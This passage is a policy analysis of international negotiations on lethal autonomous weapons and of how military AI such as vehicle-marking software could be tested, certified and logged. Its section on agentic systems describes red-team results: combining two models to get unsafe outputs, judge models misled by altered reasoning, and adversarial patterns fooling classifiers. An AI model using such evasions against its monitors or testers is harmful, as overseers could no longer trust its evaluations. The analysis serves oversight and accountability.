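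Some of the declaration's provisions are close to testable. An inspector could ask to see the document that defines a system's use, or a demonstration of the off switch. But the declaration gives nobody outside the state a right to either. It calls for methods, data and documentation to be open to audit by the state's own defence personnel, and it sets no standard for rigorous testing.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, have produced similar texts. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding list of 20 principles. These affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the list, but the United States and China did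 not. Support has fallen since the previous summit in 2024, when about 60 states, including the United States, backed that summit's text.

The most useful of the 20 principles for an outsider is probably the one that encourages states to share information about their national oversight where national security allows, but a state could satisfy it by publishing just an organisation chart.

### The December 2025 draft

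Work on autonomous weapons has gone further. In 2023, CCW parties mandated a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Under the CCW's consensus practice, a single state can block a decision. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a *rolling text*, a draft that he revised as delegations commented.

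The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems, meaning integrated combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand. The draft therefore covers an armed drone that searches a road and strikes whatever it classes as a military vehicle. It does not cover the vehicle-marking software, whose operator approves each box, and it would not cover most of the strikes that American forces have planned with Maven.

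The table sorts the draft's main clauses by how strongly they are worded and how fully an outsider with access to the evidence could test compliance with them.

| Clause | Wording | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL | "Prohibited" | Hardly, since IHL sets no error rate |
| No use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires | "Prohibited" | Partly, by comparing predicted with actual effects in trials |
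| No making, buying or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except small stocks for training and countermeasures | "Shall" | Stocks are countable, but only after someone has classified the weapon |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Is needed" | Not without a further definition |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | "Should" | Yes, if the army writes the limits down first |
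| No significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention | "Should" | Yes, from logs, once someone defines "significant" |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | "Should" | Yes, in a trial with a time limit |
| Operation inside a defined perimeter, against military objects only | "Should" | The perimeter, yes; the nature of the objects, partly |
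| Legal reviews, including after modifications with a significant impact | "Should" | Whether a review happened, yes; whether it was any good, hardly |
| Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | "Should" | Whether tests happened, yes; the draft has no pass mark |
| Measures against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust the machine | "Should" | Hardly, since states need only act "as much as possible" |
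| Effective internal investigation of incidents that may have broken IHL | "Must" | Whether a procedure exists, yes; whether it is effective, partly |

The draft mostly uses "must" for duties that states already have, such as the ban on attacking civilians, and these are generally the hardest to test. Most of the clauses that an outsider could measure use "should". This pattern is probably deliberate, since states can easily accept "must" where it changes nothing. The draft has no legal force, but a treaty based on it might well follow the same pattern.

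Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements come closest to rules an auditor could use. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search ten kilometres of road for two hours and strike at most three military trucks. The drone's position log and weapon count would show whether it stayed within the limits on duration, area and number of strikes. Its camera recordings could help show whether it struck only military trucks.

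The draft, however, contains no figures, so an army could allow 500 strikes over a month and still have set a limit. A single maximum makes little sense for both a ship's gun and a drone over a road, but a treaty could require commanders to record their limits before each mission and keep the logs afterwards. Compliance could then be tested without diplomats having to choose a number.

A limit on strikes reduces the harm the drone can do but does not make it more accurate. On a road where most vehicles are civilian, about a third of the drone's marks would be wrong, as with the vehicle-marking software. If it picked its targets at random from those marks, about one of its three strikes would hit a civilian vehicle. Without the limit, it could eventually strike all 45 wrongly marked vehicles. An army could obey the limit and still deploy an inaccurate weapon, so the testing clause also needs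 a measurable standard.

Under the draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It gives examples of how to do this, including a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations, but doesn't specify how much control is enough. One army might consider it sufficient for an officer to approve a drone's mission hours before a strike, while another might insist that someone watch the video and be able to call off each strike, and both could claim that their approach suits the context.

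### What the experts cut in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report at the end of their last session. It is officially dated 4 September, but the chair stopped the clock that evening, according to a United Nations transcript, and delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

The report contains a new description of an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that weapons and technology need only be "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. The chair told delegations that the meaning was the same. Sari doubts it, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may attack, and the combination can change from hour to hour. Parts of such a network could fall within the description merely because they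 can contribute to an autonomous attack, and they might then need a weapons review under Article 36.

On its own, with an operator approving boxes, the vehicle-marking software is still a decision-support system. If an army connected it to armed drones that could act directly on its marks, the software might count as part of an autonomous weapon. The chair recorded before adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An army therefore could not avoid the classification just by labelling the product as advice.

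The chair also distinguished between a class of targets, from which the system chooses, and a specific group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses within a class remains covered. The Pentagon's directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

The next table compares the December draft with the adopted report where accounts of the negotiations identify a change. Its sources are Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), a statement Türkiye made a few hours before adoption, and a statement France made at a preparatory meeting the following week, taken from the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

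| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal review of weapons** | "Should" | Kept, with "must" in the text shortly before adoption |
| **Review of modified weapons** | "Should" | Absent |
| **Limits on a system changing its own mission** | "Should" | Absent |
| **Attention to ethical considerations** | "Should" | Removed |
| **Application of the rules to design and development** | "Must" take the rules into account | References removed |
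| **Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability** | Not mentioned; added in 2026 | Removed |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The two countries also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that they made their changes over about 15 hours, with cameras off and civil society out of the room. Each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

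Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States was milder, telling the same meeting that the group had not had enough time to agree on some topics, including when and how states should review modified weapons.

The international text apparently would not require new reviews or tests if a supplier retrained a drone's software. Lack of time is a weak explanation for this gap, because the December draft already had a clause on modifications and the Pentagon's directive already requires new reviews and tests after substantial changes.

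The removal of *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, and *reliability* is also a significant loss. Neither word would have set a standard by itself, but a later treaty could have based a duty to keep logs on traceability and a duty to measure error rates on reliability. Mexico had welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability because it saw them as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability.

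The report keeps prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL and affirms that compliance requires "control and human judgment". Greece explained that it could accept the new word order because the text makes clear that humans exercise control. Italy noted that they may do so "directly or indirectly". On that wording, an officer who set a drone's route in the morning could plausibly claim to have indirect control of it all afternoon.

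Russia, the United States, China and India still accepted the text. India told the preparatory meeting that the text builds on the group's 11 earlier guiding principles and makes them more concrete. The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Its committee chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. The protocol would be a treaty attached to the CCW and would bind the states that joined it. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027.

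Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the hallways. It describes how the proposal shrank between Friday afternoon and early Saturday, 21 November:

1. States would negotiate a "framework protocol".
2. They would negotiate a "protocol".
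3. They would negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol.
4. The presumption disappeared.
5. At about 2:00, they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

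The experts will resume in 2027 and keep drafting until 2028. The conference left it to them to recommend whether their text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Losing the presumption of a protocol and the reference to prohibitions probably mattered more than losing the word "negotiate", which critics concentrated on. A group can write good rules even if it calls its work elaboration. But with both phrases gone, Russia can argue in every session that the mandate requires neither a treaty nor a ban. The group must agree by consensus, so the states that removed the phrases can block any attempt to restore them.

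### What the ICRC wants a treaty to contain

The ICRC has recommended new binding rules since 2021. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An auditor could test part of this by asking an army to predict how a weapon will behave in a trial and then running the trial. Someone would still have to decide how large a gap between prediction and result makes a weapon unlawful.

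The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to apply force against people. Compliance would be much easier to check, because the type of target appears in the weapon's design, training data and orders. The ban is also far more contentious. For example, it would rule out a sentry gun that fires at approaching soldiers, however accurately it identified them. Neither the December draft nor the accounts of the September report contain such a ban.

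For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes four kinds of restriction:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Scale:** limits on duration, area and number of strikes, so that a human can judge each attack in its circumstances.
- **Situations:** for example, only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human supervision:** people must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

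These rules would tightly restrict the armed drone. It could attack an army truck, which is military by nature, even though the driver might die. It could not attack a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, although IHL may allow a human to attack the lorry because of how the enemy is using it. If a treaty adopted the ICRC's example of a place without civilians, the drone probably could not operate at all on a public road with 900 civilian vehicles.

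These restrictions would prevent an army from making some otherwise lawful attacks, but they would give outsiders something definite to check. It is much easier to establish whether a target was a lorry than whether it was reasonable to conclude that the lorry contained ammunition. The December draft includes several of the ICRC's ideas, including limits on scale and on targets, but words them as recommendations, using "should".

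### Who is for a treaty, and who is against it?

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW parties, about 55 percent of the treaty's 128 parties. During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whose count may include states that are merely open to such an instrument. These figures measure different things, so the rise from 42 to 98 overstates how many governments changed their positions.

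Nobody appears to have published a count of the states that oppose binding rules. A count would be of limited use, since one determined objector can block agreement in the CCW.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it objected because existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. However, the law can apply without requiring anyone to show evidence of compliance, as is the case with weapons reviews.

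A drone that recognised civilian vehicles better than a tired pilot would save lives. The argument that such weapons reduce harm depends on their error rates, which Russia could publish to support it. A treaty with measurable standards would favour accurate weapons over inaccurate ones. Letting each state choose its own form of control is a worse idea, because a state could call almost any arrangement control and nobody could show otherwise.

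The United States did not reject a treaty outright in September. It called for a mandate of several years, more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical matters, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply international humanitarian law to these weapons. Testable rules require this kind of detailed work, since ambassadors can't settle test methods in a plenary session. But the American position in November seems harder to explain as a wish for more time, because the majority had offered talks until 2028 and the final text does not commit the group to producing binding rules even then.

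Türkiye said that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. It joined the September consensus on the understanding that "must" only reflects duties each state already has, and that "control" does not require constant direct human control. It also insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Its concern about sharing these is reasonable, though a treaty could require an army to report results from an agreed test without disclosing either.

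India argued that states face different security conditions, that the technology changes quickly and that rules should not stigmatise it. India wants the experts to keep deliberating and to compare how countries apply the agreed elements. China welcomed further rules but committed only to a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

In response to calls for more discussion, Austria said that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the experts had failed to settle in their last week. It wants a treaty partly to prevent each country from developing its own interpretation of the law. South Africa thought returning to open-ended discussion would be hard to justify after more than ten years. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, which might help the rules keep up with technology. For instance, a binding protocol could require tests and records, while a separate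 technical annex could set out methods that experts revise every two years.

Panama was the bluntest. If the group was only going to repeat itself, it suggested, states should cut its meetings to five days.

### Routes around the veto

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). That deadline will pass without a treaty, and supporters now have three main ways to get around the consensus rule.

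One option still inside the CCW is Article 8 of the convention, which Panama suggested exploring. It lets any party propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference to consider the proposal if a majority of parties agree. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus. Opponents could therefore block a protocol even if supporters forced a conference.

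The UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by a vote rather than by consensus, so no single country could veto a mandate. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Many of them might not vote for treaty talks, since supporting a resolution commits a government to very little.

A group of willing states could also negotiate their own treaty and invite others to join later, as states did with anti-personnel landmines. This is probably the fastest way to get strict rules. The drafters could restore the clauses on modified weapons and traceability, and even adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, without Russian or American consent.

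Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. Even some states friendlier to regulation shared this concern. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, and South Korea stressed the importance of including all major states. These states fear competing sets of rules, with the largest military powers following the weakest set.

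A treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join cannot bind them, which is a serious weakness because both have large armed forces that use AI. It could still affect weapons makers. If the treaty's parties bought only drones that kept mission logs and had disclosed error rates, a company that wanted to sell to them would have to meet both requirements. It might then be cheaper to do the same for every drone it made, although an American or Russian commander could still turn the logs off.

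## How much evidence is enough before a system is used?

A treaty, directive or contract could require a drone maker to disclose its error rates, but a rate means little unless readers know how many trials produced it. A system that misidentifies 5 of 100 civilian vehicles has the same 5 percent error rate as one that misidentifies 500 of 10,000, but the second result is much stronger evidence. Statisticians can calculate how much stronger, provided the trial conditions resemble those in which the army will use the system.

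### How many trials?

The simplest case is a trial in which nothing goes wrong. If the software wrongly marks a share *p* of civilian vehicles, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want that chance to be small for any error rate they would find unacceptable. If *C* is the confidence they want, they need this many trials without a failure:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

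To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent, the software must complete 299 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, it must complete 2,995. The 95 percent confidence level means software with an error rate at or above the limit would pass the full set of trials at most one time in twenty.

A trial that allows no failures will often fail good software. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, inside a 1 percent limit, would make no mistakes on 299 vehicles only about 22 percent of the time. Testers can allow one mistake and keep the same 95 percent confidence if they use 473 vehicles. They have to choose the number of vehicles beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding vehicles until the result looks good no longer has that confidence.

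The supplier of the vehicle-marking system tested it on 100 civilian vehicles, and it wrongly marked five. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 10 percent. On the road where 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are civilian, the operator might therefore see about 90 wrong marks alongside 95 right ones, rather than the 45 wrong marks expected at the 5 percent rate found in the test.

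The formula also requires independent and representative trials. Three hundred video frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause one in the next. Testers can fix that by filming more trucks, but this won't make the trials representative if all the trucks are on roads unlike those where the system will be used.

### When targets are rare

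The mix of traffic matters most when military vehicles are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are military, and the software is right 95 percent of the time on each kind. It flags as military 95 of the military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 16 percent of the 590 flagged vehicles are military.

A single accuracy figure hides this problem. Software that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would still classify 99 percent of the vehicles on this road correctly.

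The table shows what an army must demand on different roads if it wants 95 of every 100 marks to be right, assuming the software finds 95 percent of military vehicles.

| Military share of traffic | Marks that are right if the software flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles | Highest civilian error rate the army can accept | Civilian vehicles in a trial with no wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent, as in the supplier's trial | 99.4 percent | 45 percent | 6 |
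| 50 percent | 95 percent | 5 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 68 percent | 0.56 percent | 538 |
| 1 percent | 16 percent | 0.05 percent | 5,931 |

As military vehicles become rarer, the army needs better software and a much larger trial to show that it is better. The supplier's trial included only 100 civilian vehicles, so it could not have shown that the software met the army's target on either of the last two roads, however good the software was.

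Whether 95 in 100 is the right target depends on what happens to a flagged vehicle, so the army cannot settle the question with statistics alone. If analysts study each flagged vehicle for an hour before anyone considers a strike, a list in which only 16 percent of the vehicles are military may be useful, because it leaves them 590 vehicles to study instead of 10,000. If a drone attacks whatever the software flags, using the same list is indefensible.

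### When conditions change

Engineers can sometimes make real-world conditions more like those of the trial. Kwik gives the example of autonomous vehicles, for which designers have added clear signs and removed clutter to reduce surprises. Armies can rarely do this on a battlefield.

Some surprises come from terrain and weather. Kwik describes an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a cat. Image classifiers took it for an elephant, although people could still see the cat's outline. A vehicle classifier that relied on texture might do well on a dry test range and badly on a muddy road. The think tank CNAS (2025) also warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

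An enemy creates a harder problem by choosing what the software sees. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 makes the software mistake a military truck for a civilian one. A random trial of 2,995 trucks would leave out that pattern about three times in four. An enemy who discovered it could paint it on every truck, and the software would misidentify nearly all of them. Kwik points out that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, which the defender can't guard against without knowing about it.

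Enemies can also use civilian vehicles. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) imagines a convoy of identical pickup trucks, of a type that civilians and irregular fighters both drive. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, wants armies to test software on thousands of ambiguous scenes and to have red teams try to fool it into breaking the law of war. This would show commanders where the software fails. But if the two groups' trucks look the same from the air, further tests will only measure the failure more precisely, and the army should stop using the software on such convoys.

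*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes *search-based testing*, in which a program generates simulated scenes and steers towards those that make a system fail. Engineers have used it on automatic emergency brakes for cars. Sofia and colleagues think the same method could find jamming or false signals that mislead a drone, though it still needs validation in military conditions. The search doesn't produce an error rate, because it picks difficult scenes on purpose, so an army would also need random trials.

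### What to test again after an update

According to Sofia and colleagues, every update, retraining run, reconfiguration or sensor replacement can change how a system behaves, and each needs fresh evidence. What the army has to repeat depends on the change. For the vehicle-marking system, it might look like this:

- **A retrained model:** both error rates, on every kind of terrain in the approval, plus every scene that an earlier version got wrong.
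- **A new camera or flying height:** both error rates, on footage from the new camera or height.
- **A new screen layout:** a trial with operators, since the model's own error rates should stay the same.
- **A new region or season:** a fresh count of the traffic and a trial on local footage, even though the software is the same.

The last case is easy to overlook because nobody has released a new version.

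A retest also has to be large enough to detect the change. When retraining raised the civilian error rate from 5 to 8 percent, a repeat of the 100-vehicle trial would have been weak evidence, because a version that still had the 5 percent rate would produce eight or more wrong marks about one time in eight. With 400 civilian vehicles, testers would detect such a rise about four times in five. The supplier must not have trained the new version on those vehicles, or the trial will mostly measure memorization.

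### A safety case for the vehicle-marking system

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out everything that has to be true for the test results to matter. For the vehicle-marking system, the main claim might be that on three named roads, by day and in the dry season, at least 95 of every 100 marks are right. That claim depends on five others:

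1. The software finds at least 95 percent of military vehicles and marks at most 5 in 900 civilian ones. The evidence is a trial with no mistakes on 59 military and 538 civilian vehicles.
2. At least one vehicle in ten on those roads is military. Analysts count the traffic by hand, from recent footage, and repeat the count every week.
3. The trial footage resembles the roads. Testers compare the light, dust, vehicle types and camera height.
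4. The army is using the version that passed. An inspector can check the version number.
5. Someone will notice if any of this stops being true and can suspend the system. The evidence is a named officer and a successful drill.

The supplier's original argument would have failed at the second claim. A full safety case would also have to cover operators who approve wrong marks and civilians near a correctly marked truck.

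Richard and colleagues recommend that someone take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and that the evidence expire under defined conditions. In this example, approval could lapse when the rains begin, when the supplier changes the model, or when the military share of traffic falls below one in ten.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known warning about safety cases comes from a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In his later speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the cause was fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

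BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* links the safety case to new regulations in 2002. The work took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. That report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

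The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise". An inspector could have confirmed that the document existed and that an independent adviser had taken part, yet learned very little about the aircraft.

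This is evidence against treating a safety case as a form to fill in, but it doesn't show that safety cases are useless. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave wrote this with hindsight, but fuel near a hot pipe is the kind of hazard a safety case is supposed to find.

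An army could easily repeat the mistake with the vehicle-marking system. After six months without a complaint, its staff might assume that the software works, even if nobody has checked who was in the trucks. A safety case is more likely to reflect real analysis if writing it changed something, such as a limit on use or the design of a trial. The army could pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, and have the approving officer read both arguments.

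### Systems that act in many steps

Trials and safety cases are harder to do well for *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own tools and sources, and may remember earlier sessions. Richard and colleagues studied how to test these systems in command and control, the work of directing military forces. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them.

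The 299-trial calculation also assumes that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent that remembers the first trial is not the same system in the second. Mistakes can also accumulate. An agent with an independent 99 percent chance of getting each step right will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82 percent of the time. Real agents may do better or worse, because each step affects the next.

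Testers also assume that their evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. In one hypothetical scenario, an agent maintains a naval group's picture of its surroundings from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences mixed with sensor observations, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. The agent's memory gradually changes its behavior, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

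Another assumption is that testers can sort similar cases into groups and try one from each. In a second scenario, an agent proposes to reassign two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas, and the other is protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A tester who grouped both as "unit reassignments" might try only the harmless reassignment.

Testing agents separately is not enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system, but a planning tool made of several agents could have a similar weakness.

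Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support a claim as broad as "the agent is reliable." With further development, the methods might support narrower claims, such as that the agent stays within a declared role or that its results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. An army could detect gradual change in an agent by keeping a frozen copy of the version it tested, giving that copy a sample of real inputs, and comparing its answers with those of the agent in service.

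Someone also has to decide which answers are right. This is difficult when testing a language model that proposes strikes, because the law on proportionality doesn't specify the correct answer for each case. Callahan suggests checking whether the model offers a smaller munition or a non-violent option when a clinic stands near the target. Scale AI and CSIS built a related test for foreign policy and found that models recommended escalation more readily to the United States and Britain than to China, Russia or India. An army could use such a finding when choosing a model to buy, but it would still have to decide how much bias to accept.

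Using another AI model to grade a system's performance saves time but adds a weakness. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge model's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They would use such judges to explore problems, but not to certify a system.

Richard and colleagues did not test any agents themselves, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps. But the Pentagon describes a similar problem. Although its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests, it acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the necessary tools are still emerging.

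### What buyers ask for in a hurry

In 2025, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran an exercise at its five regional consultations. The exercise shows what buyers might demand under time pressure. Afina reports that participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance vehicles, and software to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force. For each system, participants chose their top three from ten assurance measures.

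The table shows five of the measures. Each cell gives the lowest and highest percentage of the vote among the five regions. Each participant had three votes, so a measure that everyone chose would get about 33 percent.

| Measure | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 3–23 | 7–25 | 16–19 |
| Regular performance reviews | 13–21 | 16–19 | 9–16 |
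| Supplier's responsibility for consistent reliability | 13–29 | 13–24 | 7–21 |
| Access to test methods, training data and other pre-deployment information | 0–21 | 9–18 | 3–17 |
| Independent third-party audits | 0–13 | 0–5 | 1–16 |

Participants' most consistent priority was legal review of decision-support software, which roughly half of them chose in every region. This is encouraging because American legal reviews could leave such software out.

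Independent audits did poorly, partly because participants worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the auditors or having another government body or a parliament do the audits. The exception was Europe and North America, where audits of decision-support software got 16 percent, the same as legal reviews.

Afina treats the votes as indicative, not as regional positions. Some groups were evidently tiny, because the Latin American and Caribbean percentages fit a total of eight or nine voters.

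None of the ten measures included a pass mark or specified who should set one. A buyer could obtain all of them and still not know which result should stop the purchase. Two months would probably be enough to run the vehicle-marking system on recorded footage of 538 civilian vehicles, but it would not be enough to film the same roads in another season.

### Who sets the pass mark?

The existing regimes mostly leave the pass mark, and access to the detailed results, with the army or the supplier.

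| Regime | Who sets the pass mark | Who sees the raw results |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons review under Article 36** | The state's reviewer, if anyone does | The reviewer and the ministry; other states have no right to them |
| **Armed forces' own rules** | Defence officials | Military testers and approving officials; in the United States, Congress gets reports on autonomous weapons |
| **Supplier's internal review** | The supplier | The supplier, and any evaluators it lets in |
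| **Procurement contract** | The army and the supplier, by agreement | The supplier, and the army if the contract entitles it to the data |
| **International texts so far** | Each state for itself | Each state's own personnel |

Most of those who set the pass mark therefore have an interest in selling or fielding the system. The Pentagon's test office is a partial exception. It is independent of the armed services but not of the defence secretary, who cut its staff.

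The army can reasonably set the pass mark because it understands the mission and has to weigh the risk of waiting. A separate tester with security clearance should choose the test footage and control who sees the results.

### Are fixed thresholds too slow, or too easy to game?

Sofia and colleagues point out that armed forces buy platforms for decades but may need to change their software within days or hours. An army that ran a field trial with 2,995 vehicles before every update would often be using old software against an enemy who had already adapted.

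But much of that work needs doing only once. After the army has filmed and labelled several thousand vehicles, it can run each new version on the footage automatically. Sofia and colleagues also propose *incremental certification*, in which a change to one part of a system requires rechecking only the safety arguments that depend on that part. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from American medical-device regulation, which lets a maker get a limited range of future changes approved in advance.

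Both ideas work best for small, self-contained changes. Retraining can alter how a model treats any vehicle, so the army would still have to repeat the whole image test. Incremental certification is also not yet ready for defence use. Sofia and colleagues, whose research institute offers to help develop it, expect a demonstration between 2027 and 2029.

A fixed pass mark can also encourage cheating. A supplier might train on footage that resembles the test, choose easy roads, or keep submitting versions until one passes by chance. If ten versions that should fail each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40 percent.

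The army can publish the pass mark while keeping the footage secret. It can also name the roads before the trial, replace some of the footage each time, and count failed attempts. These precautions won't stop every form of cheating, but a vague standard is easier to exploit, since a supplier can claim "sufficient confidence" after almost any trial. Richard and colleagues would, however, keep the alarm thresholds for a system in use secret, presumably because an enemy who knew them could stay just below them.

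In an emergency, an army may have to use the software before the full trial is complete, but it can limit that use to what the evidence supports. If the software marks none of 100 civilian vehicles as military in a trial, the result supports an error rate below 3 percent for civilian vehicles. If it also finds 95 percent of military vehicles, at least 95 of every 100 marks should be right on roads where at least two in five vehicles are military. The army could start with those roads and add others as the trial grows.

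## What must be recorded, and who may read the records?

An army that uses the vehicle-marking software only where trials support it will still sometimes strike a civilian vehicle. Suppose relatives report that a truck the army destroyed was carrying a family. The trials show how often such mistakes happen, but an investigator trying to explain this one needs whatever the software and the people using it recorded at the time.

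### A record of one strike

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that military systems log the model chosen and its version, the prompts, any rules a request triggered, each human intervention and the outcome. Morgan (2026), writing about business software, would also log the policies in force at the time of a decision and have the software save its explanation at that moment. Both papers are conceptual and don't test their designs in use.

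Here is what the record of an invented strike might contain, after the supplier has retrained the vehicle-marking model:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Number and time** | Record 412, opened 3 May, 10:42:07 | Whether any record is missing from the sequence |
| **Model version** | 2.0; the legal review covered 1.0 | Whether the army was using an approved version |
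| **Settings** | Mark any vehicle that scores 0.75 or more | Whether someone had lowered the threshold |
| **Input** | Camera 3, height 3,000 metres, 15 minutes of video attached | Whether dust, angle or distance hid the truck's features |
| **Output and confidence** | Box 7, "military truck", score 0.81 | What the software proposed |
| **What the operator saw** | Live video with 15 boxes and their scores; no warning about the version | What the operator could have known |
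| **Time taken** | 3 seconds | Whether there was time for a second look |
| **Decision** | Operator 22 approved box 7 and gave no reason | Whether this operator ever rejects a box |
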